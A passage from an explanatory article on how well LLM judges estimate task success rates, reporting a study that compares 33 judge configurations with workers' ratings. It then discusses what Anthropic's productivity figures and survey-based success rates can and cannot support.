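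Lyu and Thompson measured the share of answer pairs that a judge ranked in the same order as the worker. They used only pairs of answers to the same example that the worker had scored differently, and they counted a judge's ties as half. The measure is similar to AUROC, and chance is 0.5. The median configuration got 0.631, and the best one that scored nearly all the answers got 0.658.

All 33 judges did better than chance, but a simple formula based on the words in each answer scored 0.643. The researchers had fitted the formula to 36,649 of the workers' ratings, an advantage most of the judges didn't have.

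The judges differed far more in how many answers they found acceptable. Workers gave 61.1% of the test answers a score of 7 or more.

| Judge | Pairs in the workers' order | Average score minus workers' average | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | −3.23 | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on the ratings, answers shown together | 0.658 | −0.65 | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, answers shown one at a time | 0.545 | +0.12 | 78.4% |
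| Qwen3.5-9B trained on the ratings, answers shown one at a time | 0.596 | +1.21 | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.507 | +0.91 | 97.9% |

Opus 4.7 and the version of Qwen that saw answers one at a time ranked answers equally well, but one accepted 3% of them and the other 90%. A nearly correct average score doesn't guarantee an accurate acceptance rate either. GPT-OSS-120B had such an average, but its scores were bunched near the cutoff, so its acceptance rate was 17 points too high.

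An evaluator who picks the judge with the best ranking can therefore get a poor estimate of the success rate. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half of the test tasks and checked it on the other half. The average error in the acceptance rate was 10.5 points when they chose by ranking and 5.8 points when they chose by acceptance rate. Combining several judges, or several verdicts from one judge, didn't fix the problem.

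Fitting the judge's scores to workers' ratings could bring the estimated acceptance rate within 0.1 points of the workers' rate. A constant that ignored the judge could do the same, because the ratings used for fitting already gave the workers' rate. The fitted scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the earlier bound on what a judge can add, 100 human ratings plus unlimited judge verdicts would be at most as informative as about 109 human ratings.

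These numbers measure disagreement with workers, who may be wrong. Opus 4.7 might have detected real faults that the workers missed, although it's hard to believe that 97% of the answers needed editing. Each answer had only one rating, so the study can't show which judgment was right. The researchers had also looked at the test results repeatedly while developing the judges, so they treat most of these findings as exploratory.

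### Ranking outputs, ranking tasks and stating a rate

Suppose the office's model gets 90% of notice periods and 70% of repair summaries right. A harsh judge passes 45% of the notice periods and 20% of the summaries, while a lenient judge passes 99% and 95%. Both judges rank the tasks correctly, so the office can use either to decide which task to give the model first. But if notice periods are worth checking when the model gets fewer than 95% right, the lenient judge would wrongly lead the office to stop checking them. The harsh judge would make the office think the model usually fails at both tasks. Any judge that distorts the two rates but keeps their order leaves the choice of first task unchanged, but can reverse the decision about checking.

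A judge can be good at ranking outputs within a task but bad at ranking tasks. For example, a judge might see five answers at a time and always score them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, from worst to best. Even if it ordered every set correctly, with a pass mark of 7 it would pass 60% of the answers on every task.

One of the judges, the trained version of Qwen, ranked answers to the same task better when it saw them together, along with a worked example, than when it saw them one at a time. But the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096, and the correlation for occupations fell from 0.254 to 0.087. Both falls recurred on a second set of tasks and workers, for which Lyu and Thompson had fixed their criteria in advance. Four models without this training showed no clear fall, so it isn't a general effect of showing answers together. Each task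 had only a few ratings, so the workers' averages were very noisy, which keeps all of these correlations low.

The same distinction applies to Anthropic's figures. If Claude's verdicts are directionally accurate across tasks, they support the finding that it does better at everyday personal tasks than at software development, but they don't establish the 67% success rate that the productivity adjustment depends on. The judges in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* assessed different material on a different scale, so their errors can't be used to correct the 67%, but they do show that evidence about ranking is a poor substitute for checking the success rate itself.

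### Questions for any published rate

A law office might find the survey's 49.8% success rate for legal tasks. Before using it, the office should ask which cases the rate covers, what counted as a success, who judged the outcomes, how many there were, how the researchers chose them, and which model version produced the outputs.

The legal figure comes from 600 ratings. If those were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. But each worker rated five answers to one example, so there were only about 120 examples. If the five answers to an example always passed or failed together, the margin would be about 9 points. The examples were only about 150 words long, so none could have included a full lease. The figure also averages over models from as far back as 2023. The office can reasonably conclude that legal writing was harder for these models than many other kinds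 of work, but it can't use 49.8% as an estimate for its repair summaries.

| Question | Anthropic's index, January 2026 | Worker survey | Test of judge models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cases? | Whatever users brought to Claude | Short examples written by GPT-5, on tasks suited to AI | Part of the survey |
| Which criterion? | Claude completed the task | A manager would accept the answer without edits | Same as the survey |
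| Who judged? | Claude, from the transcript | People reporting experience of the job | 33 judge configurations, compared with the workers |
| How many outcomes? | A small set of human ratings, used only to check the judge | 60,845 ratings, if acceptability to a worker is the criterion | 4,501 ratings, on the same condition |
| Chosen how? | Random transcripts, but human checks only where users sent feedback or on internal and synthetic data | Workers picked a task from a list for their occupation | Tasks and workers kept separate from the training data |
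| Which model version? | Claude models in use just before Opus 4.5 | 41 models from June 2023 to August 2025 | Answers from 47 model variants |
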